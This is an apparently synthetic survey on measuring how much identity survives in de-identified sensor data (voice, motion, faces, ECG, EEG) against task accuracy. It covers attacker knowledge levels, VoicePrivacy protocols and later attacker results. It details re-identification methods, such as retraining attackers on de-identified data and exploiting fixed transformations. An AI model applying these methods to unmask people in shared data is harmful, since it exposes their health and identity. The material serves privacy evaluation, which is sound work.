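# Measuring the Identity Left in De-identified Sensor Data Against Task Accuracy

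## De-identified sensor data and the parts of an evaluation

In the privacy literature, sensor data means recordings that a device makes of a person's body or behaviour. A microphone records a voice, a depth camera tracks joint positions, a smartwatch logs pulse and wrist movement, and electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical activity of the heart (an electrocardiogram, or ECG) or the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Hospitals, game companies and research groups share these recordings for uses such as transcribing speech or scoring sleep stages. De-identification means altering the recordings to make it harder to tell whose they are. Anyone who evaluates a de-identification method has to measure how much identity is left in the altered data and how well the data still works for such uses.

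Companies often de-identify sensor data by deleting names, addresses and device details while leaving the signal unchanged. *Slice it up* (Lange, Christen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this protects people who wear smartwatches. The researchers compared short slices of signal with the stored recordings of 15 people, using a distance measure that stretches one series to align it as closely as possible with another. They trained no model, yet their best attack identified the right person every time. However, the slices came from the same laboratory sessions as the stored recordings, and an attacker with a sample from another month would have a harder time.

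### Why the signal identifies people

Some of the identity in a recording comes from anatomy. *Privacy-Protecting Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues, 2021), a survey, explains that joint positions reveal limb lengths and that the length of the vocal tract sets a voice's resonances. Some comes from habit, such as the timing of a step or the swing of an arm. Heart and brain signals also differ between people. *Does de-identification of data from wearable Biometric Monitoring Technologies...* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2022) reviews 72 studies. In one, ten heartbeats identified the right person among 33 people 96% of the time, and in another, two seconds of EEG did about as well among 46 people. Only four of the 72 studies had 100 participants or more, so the review provides little evidence about large populations.

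The introduction to *MIRAGE* (Carr, Che and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a de-identifier for skeleton data, cites two results on identifying people by their movement. Accuracy was about 80% among 40 people from skeletons alone, and 94% among 55,541 virtual-reality users from 100 seconds of motion.

The 80% comes from *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021). Moon, Kim and colleagues trained three action-recognition networks to identify the person instead of the action, using NTU RGB+D 60, a public dataset of depth-camera recordings of 40 people performing 60 actions. Averaged over the three networks, the top choice was right 80% of the time, and the right person was among the top five 97% of the time. Training and test recordings came from different cameras, so the test covered a new viewpoint but not a new laboratory. Accuracy varies a good deal with the choice of network,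 ranging from 48% to 77% when Carr and colleagues trained ten action-recognition networks on the same dataset.

The 94% comes from Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*. They studied players of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. After training on five minutes of data per player, the model identified the correct player out of 55,541 with 94.33% accuracy from 100 seconds of play, 73.20% from ten seconds and 48.45% from two. Training and test data came from separate sessions, almost always on separate days. Eight features that amount to height and arm reach carried about 12 bits of information, enough to tell some 4,000 people apart. Distinguishing more people required movement data, which accounted for 73.9% of the information the model used, compared with 22.9% for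 fixed body measurements. A de-identifier that only evened out everyone's height and reach would therefore leave most of the information this model used. Beat Saber may be unusually favorable to an attacker, since all the players respond to the same kind of event and the model also received details of each block. Nair and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to other applications.

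### How de-identifiers work

The simplest approach is to suppress part of the signal or coarsen it, by dropping sensors, sampling less often or rounding. Nair, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification*, tested this on data from 500 Beat Saber players. They cut the frame rate from 30 per second to one, rounded every value to the nearest metre, and in the most drastic case kept a single number for left-hand rotation. Identification accuracy on individual 30-second stretches fell, but pooled over a player's recording it stayed at 100% every time. The attacker had a generous 400 training recordings per player. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with 511 people in which keeping only head rotation cut accuracy from 95% to 20%, which is still about a hundred times better than guessing.

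Adding random noise is nearly as simple. Lange and colleagues found that it greatly reduced re-identification from smartwatch signals while making stress detection moderately worse. Noise harmed the task more with skeleton data. When Carr and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of five centimetres to each coordinate, identification by a model trained on clean data fell from 75.4% to 21.8%, but action recognition fell from 89.1% to 7.3%. An attacker can also use the regularities of the body to filter the noise out, since successive samples resemble one another and a foot moves with its leg. Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2019) make this point about noise that is independent from one sample to the next in *Privacy and Utility Preserving Sensor-Data Transformations*.

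A more ambitious method separates a signal's content from its identity, then rebuilds the signal with another identity. Speech research has gone furthest with this, largely through the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring competition. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe its 2024 edition. Entrants' systems make an utterance sound like a different speaker, often an artificial one, while keeping the words and emotion. The equivalent for movement is retargeting, which transfers a person's motion onto someone else's skeleton. This replaces the person's limb lengths but requires that other skeleton. For EEG, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, pass the signal through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They report much lower re-identification with sleep staging preserved.

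The last family trains a transformation directly against an identity classifier. Moon and colleagues set up two networks in opposition. One alters the skeleton and the other tries to name the person from the result, and the two take turns to improve. The altering network minimises, in essence,

task error − α × identity error + β × distortion,

where α and β are weights that the designer picks. Task error comes from an action classifier that stays fixed, and distortion is the squared distance between the original and the altered skeleton. A higher α buys more concealment, while a higher β keeps the data closer to the original and lets more identity through.

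Taken literally, that formula has a loophole, because a network could learn always to turn Anna's data into Ben's and Ben's into Anna's. The classifier would always be wrong, but an attacker who worked out the swap could identify both people every time. Malekzadeh and colleagues point out this danger in *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization* (2019) and add a penalty for any confident guess, right or wrong. Moon and colleagues get a similar effect by rewarding uncertainty in the classifier's output. With the penalty, Malekzadeh and colleagues cut identification among 24 phone users from 96% to under 7%, where guessing gives about 4%, and kept activity recognition above 92%. However, the training works against one particular classifier, and a different one may still be able to identify people.

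### The holder, the user and the attacker

Nearly every evaluation assumes the same situation. A data holder has recordings of multiple people, runs them through a de-identifier and releases only the output. A user applies a task model to the release, for instance to recognise actions. An attacker gets the same release and tries to work out whose recordings it contains. The user and the attacker may be the same party. Malekzadeh and colleagues, for example, consider an app provider that honestly performs its advertised service but is curious about everything else. The names for these roles vary between papers. Carr and colleagues use "curator" and "consumer", while in the VoicePrivacy papers the "user" is the person speaking.

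The attacker needs reference recordings, whose owners are already known, to compare with the released data. These might come from a leak, a public fitness profile or an earlier enrolment in another service. A test recording is a released recording whose owner the attacker wants to find. Chikwetu and colleagues stress that matching the two reveals a person only if the reference comes with a name or other identifier. In their example, an employee with HIV joins a stroke study that releases de-identified data. The employer learns the diagnosis by matching the data to signals it already holds under the employee's name. How much the attacker knows about the de-identifier also matters a great deal, and the next section covers it.

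In identification, an attacker tries to determine which known person made a test recording. Identification is closed-set if the list of candidates is certain to include that person and open-set if it may not. In verification, the attacker tries to determine only whether two recordings come from the same person, and evaluators usually report an error rate instead of an accuracy. Open-set identification can mistake unknown people for known ones and known people for unknown ones, errors that a closed-set test cannot measure. Rahmani (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, re-identified people from ECGs with 85% accuracy in a study of 109 participants. At the best confidence threshold, the attack misclassified 15.6% of unknown people as known and 12.8% of known people as unknown.

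An attacker's accuracy means little without two reference points. The chance level is what the attacker would score by guessing, and the clear level is what the same attacker scores on the original data. Leakage is where the attacker's accuracy on the altered data falls between these two levels. A score of 10% on altered data means the alteration stopped the attacker almost completely if the clear level was 90%, but hardly at all if it was 11%.

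A recording can also reveal more than identity. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn a property of the person, such as age, sex or a medical condition. Chance levels are much higher than for identification. *NeuroPriv* (2026), a study of EEG from 36 people, puts chance at 1 in 36 for identity, 1 in 3 for age group and 1 in 2 for gender. Attribute inference also needs no reference recordings of the target. The gender classifiers of Moon and colleagues reached 87% on people who were absent from the training data. A release could therefore hide people's identities and still disclose a good deal about them, which an identification score does not measure.

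De-identification makes it harder, to varying degrees, to tell whose data it is. Pseudonymisation, as Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) define it in *A False Sense of Privacy*, replaces an identity with a substitute and deliberately keeps some link between the data and that substitute. The first two VoicePrivacy Challenges gave each speaker one new voice, so a listener could still group all of one unknown speaker's utterances. The 2024 edition required systems to treat every utterance independently. Anonymisation means that nobody can identify the people any longer, but researchers use the word loosely. Carr and colleagues say that "anonymizer" describes an intention and that they measure de-identification. Data holders sometimes assume anonymity without measuring anything. According to *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025), several ECG datasets are public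 because people are thought unlikely to be linked to them, although studies that recognise people by their ECGs report accuracies from 75% to 100%.

### A small example

Suppose a clinic holds skeleton recordings of 40 people and wants to share them for action recognition. An evaluator tests the clinic's one de-identifier with one attacker and one task. The results Carr and colleagues report for MIRAGE fit this description. MIRAGE adds a learned correction to every frame, moving each joint by about 21 centimetres on average. The attacker and the task model are copies of the same network, SGN, one trained to identify people and the other to identify 49 actions. Each can be frozen (trained on original data only) or retrained on data processed by MIRAGE.

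| Quantity | Attacker (identity) | Task (action) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes to choose from | 40 people | 49 actions |
| Test recordings | 18,932 | 15,474 |
| Chance level | 2.5% | about 2% |
| Clear level | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Frozen model, de-identified data | 10.4% | 37.0% |
| Retrained model, de-identified data | 43.4% | 83.9% |

The frozen attacker's accuracy is about a tenth of the way from chance to the clear level, and the retrained attacker's is more than halfway. Publishing only the frozen attacker's 10.4% beside the retrained task model's 83.9% would be badly misleading, even though both measurements are correct, because the first applies only if the attacker never adapts and the second only if the user does.

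The report should also include the variation between runs and the spread across people. The retrained attacker's 43.4% is a mean over five separately trained copies of MIRAGE, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. For one of those copies, the frozen attacker was right on 8.7% of recordings overall, 0.7% for the median person, and 41.2% for the most exposed of the 40 people.

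## What the attacker knows, and training it on de-identified data

In the clinic example, the retrained attacker identified the right person about four times as often as the frozen one, although both used the same network on the same test recordings. An attacker's accuracy is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what the attacker knew and what data it had.

### Describing the attacker

*Scenario of Use Scheme* (Rahman, Larson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard form for describing an attacker, with three entries. The objective is the information the attacker wants, such as a name or an emotional state. The opportunity is the attacker's access to the target, which includes recordings of the target and any knowledge of the protection. The additional resources are any other data, knowledge and computing power the attacker can use. A matching set of entries describes the defender,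 who has to block the attack while keeping the recordings usable for a purpose such as diagnosis.

In the clinic example, the stronger attacker's objective would be to name the person in each recording. The opportunity would be access to the released skeletons, labelled recordings of all 40 people and a copy of MIRAGE. The resources would be the SGN network and the means to train it.

Many papers leave these entries implicit, which makes their results hard to compare. Rahman and colleagues filled in the form for three existing studies. In the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge the attacker had a copy of the de-identifier, while in a study of gender-ambiguous voices the attacker knew nothing about the protection. A low success rate in the second study would be little evidence of how that method would fare in the first. Researchers also use the headings differently, which matters little as long as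 the paper states the information somewhere. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge of the de-identifier under resources, while the original form has it under opportunity.

### Four levels of knowledge

Evaluations differ most in what the attacker knows about the de-identifier. Speech researchers have names for the main possibilities. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*, observed that earlier studies of voice de-identification had all assumed an attacker who did not know the speech had been altered. They called this attacker ignorant and defined two stronger ones, semi-informed and informed. The first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, also used a level between ignorant and semi-informed, called lazy-informed.

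A typical attacker uses a recognition network that turns each recording into a vector (a list of numbers), so that two recordings of the same person give similar vectors. The attacker then compares the test recording's vector with those of the reference recordings. De-identification can disrupt this comparison in three places: the network's training data, the reference recordings, and the random choices the de-identifier made for the test recording, such as which artificial voice to use.

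| Level | Network trained on | Reference recordings | Random choices behind the test recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original data | Original | Unknown |
| Lazy-informed | Original data | De-identified | Unknown |
| Semi-informed | De-identified data | De-identified | Unknown |
| Informed | De-identified data | De-identified | Known |

According to *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021), lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers know the same things about the de-identifier and differ only in the speech they train the network on. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) define a precise version of the lazy-informed attacker in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*. This attacker knows the method and the setting that controls how strongly it hides the speaker, and processes its reference recordings at the same setting.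 It draws its own random numbers, never sees the ones used for the test recording, and does not retrain.

Face researchers use an older pair of terms, naive and parrot recognition. In naive recognition, the attacker trains on original images and tries to recognise de-identified ones, which corresponds to the ignorant level. In parrot recognition, the attacker trains on images de-identified by the same algorithm as the test images. Hanisch and colleagues, in *A False Sense of Privacy*, equate parrot recognition with the informed attacker, but this is only partly right. Parrot recognition is semi-informed whenever the algorithm draws random numbers. For a de-identifier without randomness, the semi-informed and informed levels are the same because there are no random choices to know. The frozen attackers of the clinic example and of similar studies are ignorant or lazy-informed, and the retrained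 ones are semi-informed or informed.

The choice of level can change the verdict completely. Srivastava and colleagues converted the speech of 29 people from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, into other people's voices. They measured the equal error rate (EER), which is the attacker's error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent. An EER of 50% is guessing, and a lower EER means a stronger attacker. On the original speech it was 4.31%. One of their methods used a neural network to separate the speaker from the content, and they tried three rules for choosing the new voice:

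| New voice | Ignorant | Semi-informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice for everybody | 27.68% | 13.64% | 4.71% |
| One voice per speaker | 32.20% | 43.03% | 0.20% |
| A fresh voice for every utterance | 30.59% | 5.42% | 5.52% |

All three rules protect about equally well against the ignorant attacker, but the third gives almost no protection against the semi-informed one, whose 5.42% error is close to the error on untouched speech. This method also ruined the speech under the third rule, so badly that a speech recogniser made more errors than there were words. But a simpler frequency-warping method that left the speech fairly usable showed a similar gap between attackers, with an EER of 27.38% for the ignorant attacker and 6.32% for the semi-informed one.

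The semi-informed attacker, in the middle row, does not know which voice each speaker received, so it draws its own for the reference recordings. The same person then has one voice in the references and another in the test, and the attacker does worse than if it had ignored the de-identifier. The informed attacker, which knows the assignment, does better than on original speech, presumably because the assigned voice itself identifies the speaker.

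*Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on evaluating speaker de-identification, calls the semi-informed attacker the most realistic of the four levels. An attacker may get hold of the de-identification software, but it is hard to see how they would learn the random voice used for each utterance.

### Why the attacker gets the algorithm

Srivastava and colleagues argue that testing a de-identifier only against an attacker who doesn't know how it works, because nobody outside the organisation will see it, relies on "security by obscurity", which the security community rejected long ago. An attacker can inspect the code on a user's device or download an open-source version. In *Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Terhörst, Huber and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a cipher has to stay secure when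 everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon put it as "the enemy knows the system being used". A de-identifier's random choices serve as its key, so one that makes no random choices has no key.

Hanisch and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when the attacker isn't trained on de-identified data. Suppose a de-identifier cuts every face image into blocks and shuffles them the same way each time. A network trained on ordinary faces fails on the shuffled images because the facial features are in the wrong places, so a test using only that network would suggest excellent protection. But the shuffle hides nothing, because reversing it restores the original image.

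The attacker does not even need to work out the reverse shuffle. Write P for the shuffle and x and y for two images. Since P only moves pixels around, it leaves the pixel-by-pixel distance between images unchanged:

‖P(x) − P(y)‖ = ‖x − y‖.

An attacker who runs the reference images through the same software and picks the one nearest to the test image will therefore name the same person as they would have with the originals. This works only because the shuffle is fixed. With a new random shuffle for every image, the reference and test images would no longer line up, and the attacker would have to find some other feature that survives the shuffling.

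Retraining is also useful even if the attacker is unlikely to get the software. A network can fail on altered data because the identity is gone or only because the data differs from what it was trained on. *Anonymizing Speech* points out that retraining removes the second cause. If a new de-identifier then scores better than an old one, the evaluator can be more confident that the new one hides more identity and that the attacker wasn't just poorly adapted to it.

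### The VoicePrivacy protocol, step by step

The VoicePrivacy Challenge has the most fully worked-out semi-informed attack. The 2020 edition tested ignorant, lazy-informed and semi-informed attackers, and the organisers have ranked entries by the semi-informed attacker alone since 2022. Tomashenko and colleagues describe the main test in the 2024 edition as follows.

1. The speakers' side runs 1,496 test utterances by 40 people through the de-identifier. Every utterance gets its own artificial voice, or pseudo-speaker.
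2. The attacker holds 438 reference utterances by 29 of these people and runs each through the same de-identifier, again with a separate pseudo-speaker for each utterance.
3. The attacker also processes a training set of 104,014 utterances, about 364 hours of speech, by 921 people.
4. On this processed training set the attacker trains a speaker-recognition network, using the true speaker of each utterance as the label.
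5. The network turns every utterance into a vector. The attacker averages the reference vectors of each known person and measures how similar the average is to the vector of a test utterance.
6. The evaluator takes the scores for 997 pairs from the same speaker and 20,653 pairs from different speakers, and computes the EER.

The attacker can create its own training data by running ordinary labelled speech through the de-identifier, so it doesn't need labelled copies of the released data. The people in the training set can be different from the people it targets.

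The rule that every utterance gets a fresh pseudo-speaker constrains the de-identifier and shapes what the attacker's network learns in step 4. The de-identifier must choose the voice without using speaker labels and draw new random numbers each time, although giving everybody the same single voice also satisfies the rule. Each training speaker contributes about 113 utterances, typically in as many different voices, all carrying the same label. The artificial voice is useless for predicting that label, so the network can improve only by finding whatever speaker information the conversion left in place. With one voice per speaker, the network could instead learn to recognise the artificial voices, which would not help on the test data, where the draws are different. This probably explains the 43.03% that Srivastava and colleagues measured.

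The 2024 attacker was still fairly modest, and the organisers have since strengthened it. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, March 2026) describes the current protocol, in which the attacker starts from a model already trained on 94,000 hours of ordinary speech rather than from an untrained network. It is then trained on about 9,000 hours of speech from various voice-conversion systems, and finally on the output of the de-identifier under test.

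The effect can be seen in the challenge's baseline de-identifiers, which the organisers carried over from one edition to the next. One of them, B4, re-creates the words in another voice with a neural audio codec. Its EER was 30.26% with the 2024 attacker (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024, *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*) and is 14.33% with the 2026 attacker. For B5, which combines linguistic features and pitch with a substitute voice, the EER fell from 34.34% to 21.28%. The 2026 test also adds pairs of speakers of different genders, but the EER on original speech fell only from 4.59% to 3.91%, so most of the fall for B4 and B5 probably comes from better training on converted speech.

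The protocol gives the attacker an advantage in the English test, because the last speech the attacker trains on comes from the same audiobook collection as the test speech. An attacker with phone calls or social-media clips as references would face a harder task.

### Retraining on faces and gait

Hanisch and colleagues extended retraining from speech to faces and gait, and their study set the method for other kinds of recording. For faces, they used 1,000 people from CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, with between 8 and 20 images each, and another 9,000 people to train a network on de-identified faces. For gait, they used motion-capture data from 57 people, with 20 walking sequences each. They ran closed-set tests, training on three quarters of each person's recordings and testing on the rest.

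They applied ten face de-identifiers, from blurring and eye masks to networks that generate a new face. They also applied three kinds of gait de-identifier, which keep only the legs or head, add noise, or keep only the change from one pose to the next. They tested these against seven face recognisers and six combinations of gait features and classifiers. They trained the attackers on original data, on de-identified data, and on mixtures that were 25%, 50% or 75% de-identified.

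On gait, the frozen recogniser scored no better than guessing against every de-identifier, but after retraining it identified people well above chance in most cases. Testing only the frozen recogniser would have made every de-identifier appear to work perfectly. On faces, retraining raised the recogniser's accuracy against eight of the ten methods.

The two exceptions on faces are k-Same-Pixel, which averages a face with others, and CIAGAN, which replaces each face with a synthetic one that shares broad traits such as sex and age. Accuracy against k-Same-Pixel was nearly the same whichever data the recogniser had trained on. Against CIAGAN, the frozen recogniser was the most accurate. Hanisch and colleagues suppose that a network could learn few useful features from the swapped faces in the training images, and that one already trained on real faces could make better use of the information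 that remained.

On gait data with noise added at the two lower levels, the recogniser did best when 25% of its training data was de-identified and worst when all of it was. On faces, one method that randomly removes pixels showed the most leakage when 75% of the training data was de-identified. A recogniser apparently needs some clean examples to learn what distinguishes people and some noisy ones to learn to handle noise. An evaluator who trains only on de-identified data may therefore understate the leakage from noise-based methods, and should try several mixtures of clean and de-identified data.

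The choice of recogniser mattered as much as the training data. When the reference images were de-identified, all but one of the face recognisers stayed below 30% accuracy against nearly every method. The exception was a version of ArcFace that Hanisch and colleagues had also pre-trained on de-identified faces from the 9,000 other people. It exceeded 60% against blurring, random pixel removal and Fawkes, a method that alters photographs to mislead face recognisers. The ready-made networks had learned their features from ordinary photographs and used de-identified ones only as reference images of the people to identify, which puts them near the lazy-informed level.

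No recogniser did best throughout, and accuracy on original data is a poor guide to which one will be the strongest attacker on de-identified data. A simple method based on principal components was the weakest on original faces, but it beat most of the others on blurred faces and on one kind of pixelated face. On gait, the strongest combination on original data was a support vector machine that received every pose in full. Against noise, the same classifier did much better with a short summary that included the average pose. This is expected if the noise is independent from frame to frame, since averaging 100 frames shrinks it tenfold. The summary did worse against the methods that add no noise.

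Hanisch and colleagues chose settings at which recognition started low, to make the effect of a better attacker visible. Their results therefore do not rank the de-identifiers, and the increase in recognition after retraining does not estimate how much a typical published evaluation underestimates recognition.

### Brain and heart recordings

Recent studies of medical signals find the same gap and give exact figures. Fuhrmeister and colleagues tested their EEG autoencoder on sleep recordings from 35 people. They trained two versions, each alongside a different sleep-staging model, and attacked both with the original identity classifier and with a new one trained on de-identified EEG. *REAN* (Ki, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a small learned correction to eight-second stretches of ECG from 186 people, and retrains the attacker on mixtures of original and de-identified data. The last column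 shows where the retrained attacker's accuracy falls between chance and the clear level.

| Data and attacker's training | Chance | Clear level | Frozen | Retrained | Share of the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, first version | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.030 | 0.65 | 75% |
| EEG, second version | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 71% |
| ECG, 20% de-identified | 0.005 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.590 | 61% |
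| ECG, 50% de-identified | 0.005 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 75% |
| ECG, 100% de-identified | 0.005 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.886 | 92% |

Fuhrmeister and colleagues note that an earlier study of EEG de-identification also brought a frozen attacker close to chance, but went no further. If they had done the same, they would have reported near-perfect protection of data from which an attacker can still identify people about two times in three. Some of the remaining identity may not come from the brain. The participants slept at home, and the researchers suggest that device noise or interference in a particular household could explain why a few people were much easier to identify than the rest. An attacker with a recording from another place and device would probably do worse.

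The ECG study is more instructive because Ki and colleagues tried several other attacks before they retrained. They filtered the de-identified signal in five ways to remove the correction, and identification accuracy never rose above 0.036. They also switched to three network designs that REAN had not trained against, and the best reached 0.092. These attackers had all learned identity from original ECGs. Ki and colleagues accordingly claim in the abstract that REAN brings re-identification to chance and that the protection holds against unseen architectures. But when they retrained on a mixture with only a fifth of the data de-identified, accuracy rose to 0.590, so testing more networks does not replace retraining them.

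The frozen attacker's result could have raised suspicion earlier. On a larger test of 20,000 windows, it identified only five correctly, an accuracy of 0.00025, while random guessing among 186 people would get about 108 right. An attacker can do that much worse than guessing only if the altered signal still depends on who the person is, in a way that leads the classifier away from the right name. REAN is trained to maximise the identity classifier's error, and its training doesn't reward leaving the classifier merely uncertain. This is the weakness that Malekzadeh and colleagues warned about with their example of swapped identities. The same effect appears in the sex classifier, which was right 14.2% of the time, so an attacker who reversed every answer would be right 85.8% of the time.

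Ki and colleagues attribute the leak to the absence of randomness. REAN always makes the same correction to the same signal, and a fixed transformation can leave patterns that a new classifier learns. They recommend random mechanisms and describe REAN as practical obfuscation, well short of irreversible anonymisation. They also call the 100% setting a worst case because it requires a fully labelled set of de-identified recordings. Calling it a worst case seems to understate the risk, since an attacker with the software and labelled original recordings can easily make such a set. Ki and colleagues report that REAN takes 0.117 milliseconds per window, so processing the roughly 815,000 windows in their training split would take about a minute and a half. The 0.886 is therefore the semi-informed result. The 20% and 50% rows would fit an attacker who could obtain only some de-identified recordings,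 perhaps from an earlier leak.

### What to report when the attackers disagree

A frozen attacker is still worth reporting, especially when it succeeds, because it needs no copy of the de-identifier and no new training, so almost anyone could carry out the attack. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, chose a weak attacker for this reason. They trained classifiers for gender, age, accent and profession on original speech only, and used the resulting profiles to look for 72 speakers in de-identified recordings. In some cases the attack worked at least as well as it did on original speech. They recommend that later work on defences also test an attacker who has the de-identifier.

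*Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025) describes an attacker that identifies speakers by how long they hold each speech sound in its context. The attacker is not retrained on de-identified speech, which the paper presents as an advantage over the usual semi-informed attacker. The same trained model can be used against any de-identifier that changes the voice but keeps the timing.

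A frozen attacker's failure is much less informative. Tsaprazlis and colleagues call protection against the ignorant attacker "necessary but not sufficient". The ignorant attacker does match some real situations, such as a company that runs a ready-made face recogniser over millions of photographs without caring how anybody altered them. The gap between the frozen and retrained results also shows the data holder how much of the protection would be lost if the software leaked. The VoicePrivacy organisers still collect lazy-informed results for later analysis, though these no longer affect the ranking.

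For the headline figure, the evaluator should use the result of whichever attacker does better, meaning the higher accuracy or the lower EER. A semi-informed attacker who finds that retraining hurts can go back to the frozen network, so its best possible result is at least as good as the ignorant attacker's. When the frozen attacker does better, as with CIAGAN or with one voice per speaker, the retrained attacker was a poor one. Reporting only the retrained result would then understate the leakage, just as reporting only the frozen result usually does. Tomashenko and colleagues likewise define the level of privacy as the lowest error rate among all attackers.

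Terhörst and colleagues built similar advice into a protocol for hiding traits such as gender in face data. They train every attack model twice, on original and on transformed data, and plot the result of the most successful one. They also set aside separate data for tuning the attackers. Evaluators should likewise use separate data to choose between frozen and retrained attackers, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. With few test recordings and accuracies near chance, this bias alone can look like a small leak.

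## Searching for the strongest attacker

An attacker retrained on de-identified data can still be a poor one. The 43.4% in the clinic example came from one network trained in one way, and a better network might name more people from the same skeletons. How much identity is left depends on what the best possible attacker could do, but an evaluator sees only the attackers they have tried. In terms of the equal error rate, and apart from sampling error,

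lowest EER among the attackers tried ≥ lowest EER that any attacker could reach.

A published EER is therefore a ceiling on the protection. A new attacker can lower it, and none can raise it.

An under-trained attacker is hard to spot because it produces a high EER, just as an excellent de-identifier does. Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks and Detection of Overestimated Privacy Protection in Voice Anonymisation*, point out that incentives make this worse. People who build a speaker recogniser want few errors, so they notice when training goes wrong, but people who test a de-identifier hope for many errors and may not notice when careless training causes them.

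### The Attacker Challenge

The first three VoicePrivacy Challenges rewarded better de-identifiers. In late 2024 the organisers instead asked teams to build better attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The teams attacked seven de-identifiers. Three were the organisers' own baselines: B4 and B5, and B3, which rebuilds speech from a phonetic transcript with an artificial voice and altered pitch and energy. The other four came from the 2024 competition, where six entries had reached an EER of 40% or more, the highest privacy category. The organisers left out two of the six that transcribe the speech and read the transcript aloud in a synthetic voice. The remaining four carry their team's number:

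- T8-5 chooses at random, for each utterance, between reading out a transcript and converting the voice with a method called kNN-VC.
- T10-2 uses a neural audio codec that separates words, speaker and emotion.
- T12-5 is B5 with smoothed pitch.
- T25-1 takes the words from the original and the speaking style from someone else's recording with a similar emotion.

Each team received the de-identified test speech, the reference and training speech in both original and de-identified form, a description of each system, and its software where available. The evaluation plan by Tomashenko and colleagues also allowed about 50 outside models, datasets and software packages. Attackers were at a disadvantage because they had to score each pair of test recording and candidate speaker from that pair's recordings alone, whereas a real attacker could study the whole release.

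The baseline was the official attacker from the 2024 competition, a standard network design (ECAPA-TDNN) without pretraining. Forty-one teams registered, and 11 of them made 55 submissions in total. The best attackers cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% of its starting value. The EERs of all four systems that had been in the top category dropped to between 22% and 28%, which puts them in the category for 20% or more.

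One team produced the best attacker for six of the seven systems. It took a recogniser already trained to tell ordinary voices apart and adapted it to the de-identified speech with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. A different team produced the best attacker for T8-5. It masked random blocks of time and frequency in the training audio and replaced the plain similarity score with a trained scoring model. In that team's paper, *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference* (2024), removing the scoring model weakened the attack more than removing the masking.

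Tomashenko and colleagues concluded that the 2024 competition had overestimated the protection, but that the best de-identifiers still offered moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. Within months, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues attacked the same seven systems in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (August 2025) and brought every EER below 25%. Arefeen, Miao and colleagues then lowered most of them further in *DAST* (2026).

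| De-identifier | Official 2024 attacker | Best challenge entry | Bakari and colleagues, best attacker | Arefeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.32% | 20.51% | 17.4% | 15.67% |
| B4 | 30.26% | 19.56% | 14.5% | 13.81% |
| B5 | 34.34% | 25.51% | 22.5% | 19.22% |
| T8-5 | 41.28% | 26.39% | 22.8% | 25.92% |
| T10-2 | 40.36% | 22.46% | 14.4% | 7.04% |
| T12-5 | 42.75% | 25.63% | 23.9% | 18.89% |
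| T25-1 | 42.13% | 27.77% | 24.1% | 20.81% |

The T12-5 row is less reliable than the others, because Bakari and colleagues got 33.2% for that system when they reran the official attacker. Even so, the overall trend is clear enough. The attack's measured error on T10-2 fell from 40% to 7% between 2024 and 2026, although the de-identifiers did not change.

### Practising on converted speech

Arefeen and colleagues got most of their improvement from additional training data. They used voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's for entertainment or dubbing, because it distorts a voice in much the same way as a de-identifier does. Their attacker trains first on more than a million ordinary utterances by 5,944 people, then on 2.6 million utterances from eight voice converters, with each utterance labeled by its original speaker. Finally, it trains on the output of the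 de-identifier under attack.

They also tested the attacker after each stage. When it had trained only on ordinary speech, it was close to guessing, with EERs above 43% on every system except T10-2. Once it had also trained on converted speech, its EERs were between 8% and 31%. At that point it beat the official 2024 attacker on all seven de-identifiers without having trained on the output of any of them. The official attacker had trained on 104,014 utterances of that output. The label "semi-informed" covers only what an attacker had access to, and two attackers with the same access can differ by 20 points of EER or more, so an evaluation that gives only the label leaves out how strong its attacker was.

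One of the seven de-identifiers, T8-5, uses kNN-VC for part of its output. kNN-VC is also one of the eight converters, so the two groups are not entirely separate, although Arefeen and colleagues describe them that way. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped their attacker much, because it gained least over the challenge winners on T8-5.

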